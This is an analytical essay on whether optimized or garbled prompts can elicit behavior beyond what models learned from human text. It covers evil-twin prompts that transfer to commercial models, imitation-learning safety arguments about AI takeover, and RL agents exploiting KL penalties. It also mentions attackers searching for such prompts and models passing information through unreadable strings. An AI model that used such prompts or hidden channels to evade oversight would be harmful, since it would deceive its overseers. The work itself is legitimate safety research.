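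The boundary between meaningful and meaningless text is hard to draw. Soatto and colleagues note that the pieces used to define meaningful text can't be as small as single tokens, since every string would then be meaningful, but they don't say how long the pieces must be. A meaningful input can also call for gibberish, as when a user asks a model to repeat a list of random letters.

Their controllability results also depend on a postulate about which sentences lead to which, and they call it the most fragile element of their analysis. They did not test it because the experiments would be too large. One condition they prove sufficient is also very strong. It requires that changing a single position in the context, with everything else fixed, can produce every possible next output exactly once. In ordinary text, changing one word in a long passage often leaves the most likely next word the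 same.

Their caution about gibberish has a simple justification in the training objective. Let P be the human distribution and M the model:

1. For a context u, let D(u) be the KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from the human one. It is the average of ln[P(y | u)/M(y | u)] over the tokens y that humans would write next, and it is never negative.
2. Pretraining minimizes the average log-loss over contexts from human text. The part of this loss that a better model could remove is the average divergence, ε = Σ P(u)·D(u), summed over all contexts.
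3. Since no term in the sum is negative, no single term can exceed the total. So P(u)·D(u) ≤ ε, and therefore

D(u) ≤ ε/P(u)

Suppose the average divergence is 0.1 nats (units of natural logarithm), which would be excellent imitation, and the prompt has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in human text. That is about the chance of drawing a particular string of six or seven tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The bound is then 0.1 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹ nats. If humans would always write one particular token next, a divergence of 10 nats would mean that the model gives that token a probability of about 0.005%, so a bound of 10²⁹ nats doesn't rule out any response.

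In a training corpus of 10¹³ tokens, this context would have roughly a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of occurring even once. If it doesn't occur, the model's response to it is never compared with a human one during training.

The same bound is also useless for most individual readable prompts. A ten-token sentence with 3 bits per token has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, which gives a bound of about 100 million nats. The training loss constrains large groups of contexts much more tightly, because the average divergence within a group is at most ε divided by the group's total probability. If readable prose makes up 90% of contexts, its average divergence is at most 0.11 nats, while the average for garbled strings that make up one context in a million could be as high as 100,000 nats.

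Models handle new readable sentences well because the network responds similarly to similar inputs, and the corpus contains many sentences similar to any ordinary one. A string of unrelated tokens may not closely resemble anything in the corpus. The bound means that a low training loss can't rule out strange behavior on such strings, though it doesn't show that the model will behave strangely. The bound also applies to the mixture account, because a model that imitates well on average may still not update on a garbled prompt as Bayes' rule would.

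### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions and sampled 100 replies to each from Vicuna-7B, a chat model. For each instruction, they then used GCG to search for another prompt that made the same replies likely. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect".

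The reply distributions of the original and garbled prompts diverged by 4.4 nats, so a typical reply to the original was about 80 times less likely after the garbled prompt, which is a small difference for a whole reply. GPT-4 saw the replies and had to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", gave a divergence of 16.3 nats, a factor of about 12 million. In many cases, the garbled prompt was a closer substitute for the original than a sensible paraphrase was.

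The garbled prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each reply answered the original instruction. Of 100 garbled prompts, 71 got the top rating on Vicuna-7B itself, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. A prompt that exploited an accident of Vicuna's parameters would be unlikely to work on models that other companies trained separately. The prompts seem to rely on something the models have in common, which is consistent with their selecting learned behavior.

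The common element may be the words that remain from the starting guess. The transferred prompts came from searches that started with GPT-4's readable guess, and "stars" remains in the example. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did worse than these on about 90% of the instructions and were only about as good as GPT-4's guesses.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, compared optimized strings with an important baseline, the same text with its words shuffled and special characters inserted. Their search started from this scrambled version and changed tokens to make two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, more likely to translate the string back into the original. They then asked ordinary questions about the content. One set of questions concerned invented entities, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and the other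 consisted of 100 easy math problems. The table shows the average accuracy:

| Questions | Models | Original text | Scrambled text | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | Two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented entities | Five others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Math | Two used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Math | Five others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The optimized strings were much easier for the models to use than the scrambled ones, even for GPT-4o, which was not used in the search. On invented entities, the five other models show a gap of 18 percentage points between the optimized strings and natural language, although Duan and colleagues describe the accuracy as on par. On math, where the relations between words matter more, six of the seven models lost 25 to 56 percentage points, while Llama-3-8B lost only 8.

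When the researchers removed one token at a time, removing words left over from the original text usually changed the model's activations most. The garbled text's activations also moved closer to the original's as the model processed the question. The model apparently picks out the familiar words and uses the question to infer how they fit together. When Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of the search, the results were much worse.

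Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found a similar pattern in prompts that had not started from readable text. They had Pythia-6.9B continue Wikipedia passages and searched for ten-token prompts that produced the same continuations under greedy decoding, keeping the 208 cases where the search succeeded. The prompt that produced "attack the body's own tissues." contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they". Most pairs of neighboring tokens in these prompts never occur in the Pile, the model's training data. But the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token typically formed a pair about as common as pairs in natural text.

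The researchers could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. Some tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others had only a few, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". These prompts look like fragments of a plausible context, with a topic and a grammatical lead-in but no sentence structure.

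In all three studies, the targets were replies to readable prompts or the readable text itself, so a successful search could only find behavior that a readable prompt already produced. The studies show that many readable prompts have unreadable equivalents, but leave open whether every unreadable prompt has a readable one. The searches sometimes failed, and the prompts they found were rarely exact equivalents.

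### Different activations, similar outputs

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-made and human-written prompts activate different units in a language model even when the outputs are similar. They suggest, on preliminary evidence, that only human-written prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained simple classifiers on a few entries of the last token's activation. The classifiers distinguished optimized from natural prompts with high accuracy, but were close to chance at distinguishing two sets of natural prompts. The optimized prompts also used tokens that are rarer in the training data, where, by the ε/P(u) argument, training constrains the model least.

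The researchers expected the activation entries that distinguished optimized prompts from natural ones to be especially important for the optimized prompts' effect. They tested this by setting those entries to zero and measuring how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers, the change was about as large for natural prompts as for optimized ones. The distinctive activations therefore don't seem to be a mechanism that only optimized prompts use.

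These findings aren't strong evidence against the mixture account, because it concerns output probabilities. Two prompts could shift the weights of the sources in the same way while producing quite different activations. The findings do suggest that a model can produce ordinary text even when its internal states are far from their usual ones.

### Outputs with no obvious source

The best evidence that inputs can do more than select learned behaviors comes from optimizing for text that no one would write. A single optimized vector made Llama-3.1 8B write hundreds of random words. A source that picks words at random would give any particular passage that long almost no probability, so the mixture could make the passage likely only if one of its sources consisted almost entirely of that passage. But the vector is not text, so the update formula doesn't apply to it. The result shows that the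 mixture account can't cover soft prompts without becoming trivial, but it isn't evidence against the account's claim about text prompts.

For text prompts, the closest evidence is that short prompts made 46% of evenly drawn tokens the model's top choice, most of them initially very unlikely. A mixture can explain this fairly easily if the prompt only has to suggest a context where the token is natural, as with "piano" after the sentence about tea. Text also often repeats itself, so a source in which repetition is normal would make any string likely after a prompt that contains it. Even a gibberish output is consistent with this account if the prompt contained it.

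A short text prompt would contradict the idea that prompts only select learned behaviors if it gave some output more probability than any source in the training data could. Nobody can calculate the probabilities each source would give for models trained on web text, so existing experiments can't establish such a case. Prompts might also do both, selecting learned behaviors when the target is ordinary text and exploiting gaps in training when it isn't.

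### Experiments that could decide

One could check the limit directly in a small model trained on known sources. Suppose a transformer learns from sequences of zeros and ones, each generated by one of two coins, which give a one 20% or 80% of the time. Any blend of the coins predicts a one with a probability between 20% and 80%. If a prompt made the network predict a one with 95% probability, that would prove the network was not just blending the two coins.

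*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) uses predictors of binary sequences that are small enough to calculate the KL divergence for every prompt up to a given length, which avoids relying on a search that may fail. However, the paper doesn't test the mixture account, and short binary sequences are common in such a model's training data. To imitate gibberish, one could add tokens to the vocabulary that never appear in the training data and check prompts that use them.

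For larger models, one could test whether prompts transfer between networks trained on the same text from different random starting parameters. Both networks would have the same sources, so a prompt that selects one of them should usually work on both. A prompt that exploits a gap in training should often fail on the second network, which may fill the gap differently. Melamed and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a related test on the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. Prompts found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but prompts found on smaller models transferred less well. The targets were again continuations of readable prompts. Repeating the test with unlikely tokens as targets, and comparing the two transfer rates, would better distinguish the two explanations. Without that comparison, a failed transfer might only mean that the prompt barely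 worked on the first network.

Researchers could also vary α by training copies of a small model on text in which an invented source, with a style found nowhere else, wrote one document in a thousand, one in a million, or none. If the mixture account is right, the shortest prompt that elicits the style should grow by about the same number of tokens for every tenfold drop in the source's frequency. If each token favors the source by a factor of four, that is about 1.7 tokens. In the copy that never saw the source, α is zero, and no prompt should work unless it describes or demonstrates the style. If an optimizer found equally short prompts for that copy, the mixture account could not explain them.

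## Is reachable behavior bounded by what humans do?

The mixture account traces an output to a learned source of text, which is hard to check when nobody can list the sources. Another argument for a limit on prompting does not require listing them. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating human writing, so a good imitator should not do what no human does. Optimized inputs may or may not break this limit, depending on whether it applies to the strings a model writes, its response to a particular input, the abilities it shows, or how often it does something on ordinary inputs.

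### The argument from imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Their own case is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans in that position would accept extinction.
2. A model that took control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
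3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
4. So it will probably not do this.

The same steps work for any behavior or ability that no human has shown. Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to ability in one of their replies, which addresses the worry that a model might treat its own recent text as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue it as it predicts the story would go. They accept that someone could arrange this on purpose. But they argue that the model would still be imitating a human author, who can describe a character taking over a fictional world without knowing how to take over the real one. The continuation would therefore contain no plan that works.

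Another worry is that a model might learn "achieve X in the best possible way" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all of its training data, and that even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from the plan of an agent that would take over the world to guarantee X.

The argument depends most on the third step. Low training loss shows that a model imitates well on the kinds of text it trained on, but by the ε/P(u) bound it is almost no evidence of how well the model imitates on any particular string that never occurs there. Cohen and Hutter discuss a deliberately written prompt, but not a prompt or vector found by an optimizer.

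### Predicting a text is not the same as writing it

A common objection to the idea that human behavior sets the limit is that pretraining rewards prediction, which can be harder than writing. If a magazine prints a sudoku followed by its solution, the author may have started with a full grid and erased numbers, but a model that reads the puzzle first has to solve it to predict the rest. A chemist who reports a measurement only has to copy it from an instrument, while a model would need to know a lot of chemistry to predict the number. The training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the best human author.

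This objection removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show that any model exceeds that ceiling. A network has a fixed number of layers and parameters. If solving the sudoku takes too many of them, training may produce a network that guesses the digits and uses its capacity for something else.

The objection also doesn't refute all of Cohen and Hutter's argument, because their argument is about what the model writes. A perfect predictor would print a correct solution after a sudoku, because one often follows in human documents, but it would not print a working plan for world domination, because no such plan follows any story in those documents. A readable prompt can therefore elicit superhuman ability where people have recorded answers that they didn't have to work out themselves, but only guesses where the documents contain only guesses.

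An optimizer might still redirect an ability that the model uses for prediction. Cohen and Hutter discuss a related argument, attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a model able to simulate a human planner must contain the ability to plan. They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of actions and a description of the actions' effects, and that imitation supplies only the inputs needed to simulate human planning. Their reply doesn't cover the possibility that an optimized vector changes these inputs.

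### Strings and responses

Every string a model can output is one a human could write, because a person can type any sequence of characters. Models do go beyond the strings people have already written, but they do this all the time in ordinary use, whenever they write a new sentence. The hundreds of random words that one vector drew from Llama-3.1 8B are surprising because they are so improbable, but a person could have typed them.

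A stricter limit would be that, after any given input, the model writes only what a person might plausibly write next. Optimized text prompts violate this limit. Vicuna-7B explained how stars form when given a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", whereas a person would probably have asked what the string meant. Models could also answer many questions about the content of the optimized strings that Duan and colleagues found, even though those strings look like noise to people.

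These responses depend on what a model has learned. Kervadec and colleagues tested untrained networks as well and found that unreadable prompts are effective only after training. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) found that gibberish prompts were less likely to produce a target text that was long or that the model gave a low probability. This is a difference of degree, and a better search could reach more of these texts.

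The limit on responses has no clear meaning for soft prompts, because people have not written replies to vectors that could be compared with the model's.

### Abilities beyond those of the people in the data

Models can exceed a person's abilities without optimized input. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, they saw digits one at a time and had to repeat them in order. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to 20.

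The researchers then asked the models to behave like human participants. This changed nothing for any model on the digit task. Adding a reminder that people have limited memory helped only a few models. On a task about who lives in which city, both instructions made GPT-5.4's scores less like those of people. Restricting the information available to the model worked better. A program called Compactor let the model save at most four notes, removed the original text, and had the model answer from the notes alone. On the digit task, this raised the similarity between human and model scores by up to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions.

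The models' perfect recall may still be good imitation of human writing, even though the people in the study remembered far less. Someone who repeats a list in a document can usually look back at it, so the copy is usually exact. The human distribution reflects writing done with notes, reference books and time to revise, so unaided memory doesn't limit it.

Chess is a clearer case of a model outperforming the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict moves in online games between players below a chosen rating. They measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players.

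The improvement came from the decoding rule. Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a favorite mistake, which is different for each player. A model that imitates the group perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of the three mistakes 20%. If we sample from the model, it finds the best move as often as each player does. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely move, which is the best one here because the mistakes split the remaining 60%.

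Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for sampling at the ordinary temperature. If every player is equally likely to have produced each example, a perfect imitation scores the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. They note that the result might change without this assumption, since the model could then give more weight to the better players.

Most of the prompt-search experiments use greedy decoding, so if an optimized prompt produces better answers than any source in the training data, part of the gain may come from always taking the most probable token.

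*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a standard transformer computed a rule absent from its training data, on a task designed so that interpolating between examples could not succeed. The paper claims only that the architecture can do this, not that any particular language model does.

So models can do things that one unaided person can't, and can outperform the best contributor to their training data. These experiments don't test whether models exceed what groups of people achieve with tools and time, since a rating of 1500 is well within the human range and anyone can copy twenty digits with a pencil.

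### What ordinary inputs guarantee

The idea that human behavior limits a model's behavior is most plausible as a claim about how often a model does something. On inputs like its training text, a model trained only to predict should rarely do what people never do. Even on these inputs, the training objective guarantees this less strongly than one might expect.

If people never take a certain action in some class of contexts and the model takes it with probability m, the model's divergence from the human distribution in those contexts is at least −ln(1 − m) nats. With a divergence of 0.1 nats, m can be as high as 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Guaranteeing that m is at most one in a million would require a divergence of about a millionth of a nat. Low loss therefore keeps such actions uncommon, but it doesn't guarantee that they are extremely rare.

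Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that new situations make this worse. They study an idealized imitator that considers every program that could have produced the human's behavior, and gives shorter programs more weight:

1. Take any program that predicts humans well. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then pursues a chosen goal almost as well as possible.
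2. The second program is longer by Δ bits, which is roughly the length of a description of the event and the goal. Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so human data can't change this ratio.

If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the second program at least about one millionth of the first program's weight. If Δ were 100 bits, that minimum would be about 10^(−30). More data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and this provably happens extremely slowly.

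A garbled prompt is an unprecedented event, but in this idealized setting it isn't enough to bring out the second program's behavior, because it leaves the ratio at 2^(−Δ). To raise the ratio, the optimizer would have to find actions that the second program would take and a human would not, and include them in the prompt.

An imitator can avoid much of this problem by asking for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 20% and 80%, the imitator takes A with probability 20%, takes B with probability 10%, and asks the human the remaining 70% of the time. On a garbled prompt, the models would presumably disagree about nearly everything,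 so the imitator would nearly always ask. A language model can't set aside probability for asking in this way, because its next-token probabilities always add up to one.

They prove that an event that would be unlikely if the human acted stays unlikely if this imitator acts. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right and that the environment doesn't react to who is acting. The bound is also very loose. In their toy example, an imitator handles restaurant requests for three clients of a travel agency and asks for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs, which is far safer than the theorem can guarantee. If the roughly half a million candidate models start with equal weight, the theorem gives a nontrivial bound on an event's probability in this example only if the human would cause the event with a probability below about 10^(−2.7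 × 10^19).

### Who supplies the content of an answer

When an optimized input makes a model write something remarkable, the model may not have been able to come up with it. Suppose a mathematician has a new proof and trains a vector until the model writes it out. The training loss compares the model's output with the proof at every step, so information about the proof passes from the mathematician into the vector. Success shows that the vector can make the model write the proof, but it is no evidence that the model can prove anything. The same is true of every experiment that gives the optimizer its target, including those where the target is random words.

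The situation changes if the optimizer has only a score. A proof checker can recognize a correct proof without containing one, and a set of software tests can recognize a working program. A search that uses such a checker might find text that nobody has written. How much of that text came from the search has a simple upper limit when the prompts come from a fixed rule:

1. Let Q(y) be the probability that one trial, which draws a prompt and runs the model, produces the output y.
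2. The probability that at least one of n trials produces y is at most n·Q(y).
3. The search can return y only if some trial produced it, so it returns y with probability at most n·Q(y).

Choosing among n trials makes any output at most n times as likely, a gain of at most log2(n) bits. Bhargava and colleagues' failed searches each tried about 300,000 prompts. A search of that size with a pass-or-fail checker could contribute at most log2(300,000) ≈ 18 bits, slightly more than the 15.6 bits needed to specify one token from a vocabulary of 50,000.

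Suppose a model has a 2^(−300) chance of writing a correct proof in any one trial. After 300,000 trials, its chance of success is still at most about 2^(−282). If a search of this size does find a proof, the model could probably already write one at least once in several hundred thousand attempts, so nearly all of the content came from the model and the rule that generated the prompts.

The limit also holds for a search that adapts to its results, if the checker returns only pass or fail. Every result before the first success is "fail", so the search has nothing to adapt to. Graded scores can help much more. Guessing a password of ten lowercase letters can take up to 26^10 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 attempts if each attempt returns only right or wrong. If each attempt also returns the number of correct letters, 260 attempts are enough, because one can change one letter at a time and see whether the count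 rises or falls.

If each trial returns one of r possible scores, n trials can supply up to n·log2(r) bits of information. An optimizer that knows its target can use the target's probability as a finely graded score, which is one reason those searches succeed so often. For an unsolved problem, someone has to find a score that rewards partial progress, and that score may reward the wrong thing.

### Has a search found an ability the model lacked?

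To show that an optimized input brings out new ability, an experiment would have to give the optimizer only a score, test the optimized input on new problems, and compare it with the best ordinary prompts, given the same number of attempts. No published experiment seems to do all of this.

Agarwal and colleagues' search for molecules comes closest. Guided only by a score, it found a molecule that scored far higher than any in the training data. But it searched over edits to activations, using matrices the researchers had trained on molecules, and its score was graded. So the experiment shows that a score-only search can go well beyond its examples, but not that a text prompt can bring out an ability the model lacks.

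Experiments with text prompts are harder to interpret. Hints raised scores on AIME problems, but those hints came from the solutions. In Nordby's chess experiment, the model struggled to make legal moves even with a long soft prompt.

Sometimes a prompt doesn't bring out an ability the model already has. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a highly optimized prompt without worked examples often did no better than random guessing on three benchmarks, while a training method that used no human labels matched training on correct labels. A model's score under one prompt can therefore be far below what it could do after a little training. If a later prompt closes the gap, it may only be revealing an ability that was already there.

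### Rare inputs and deliberate searches

Defenders of the human bound can reply that these exceptions matter little in practice. Unreadable prompts that work are rare, and finding them requires an optimizer and usually access to some model's parameters. Vectors and steering also require access to the model's internals. The worst output that a search can find is weak evidence of what a model does in typical use.

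The reply is strong for accidental inputs. A user who typed ten random tokens would have about a 1 in 10^47 chance of typing any particular string. The chance of typing a working string is higher, since many strings may have the same effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

Any limit that human behavior places on a model's reachable outputs is much weaker against someone who deliberately searches for unusual prompts. An attacker may not need the target model's parameters, since the garbled prompts that Melamed and colleagues found with Vicuna-7B often worked on commercial models too. Strange inputs could also come from other models. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that language models might share information with each other more efficiently through unnatural prompts than in ordinary language. If developers train models to communicate with each other, unreadable inputs could become common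 without anyone intending it.

### Models that learn from more than human text

The argument from imitation applies only to models whose training target is human behavior. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible, and they consider these agents a real extinction risk. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Leading models in 2026 learn from human text and then from rewards, a practice Cohen and colleagues described in 2024 as standard for all leading models.

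Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original predictive one. If the predictive model does only what humans do, the penalty should stop the trained model from doing anything else. But if, in some new situation, the predictive model gives a 1% probability to an action that no human would take, the trained model could take that action every time and diverge from the predictive model by only ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats. Its divergence from human behavior would be infinite, because humans would take that action with zero probability.

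Cohen and colleagues tested the idea by training Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, with rewards and a penalty of this kind. The trained model exploited the predictive model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviors. The researchers call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory predicts.

Reinforcement learning also searches using only scores, but it changes the model's parameters. Because each reward can affect what the model tries next, the log2(n) limit doesn't apply to the whole process. A million pass-or-fail results could contribute up to a million bits, compared with 20 bits for choosing the best of a million samples. An optimized prompt for such a model can therefore draw on abilities that came from the rewards and never appeared in human text.
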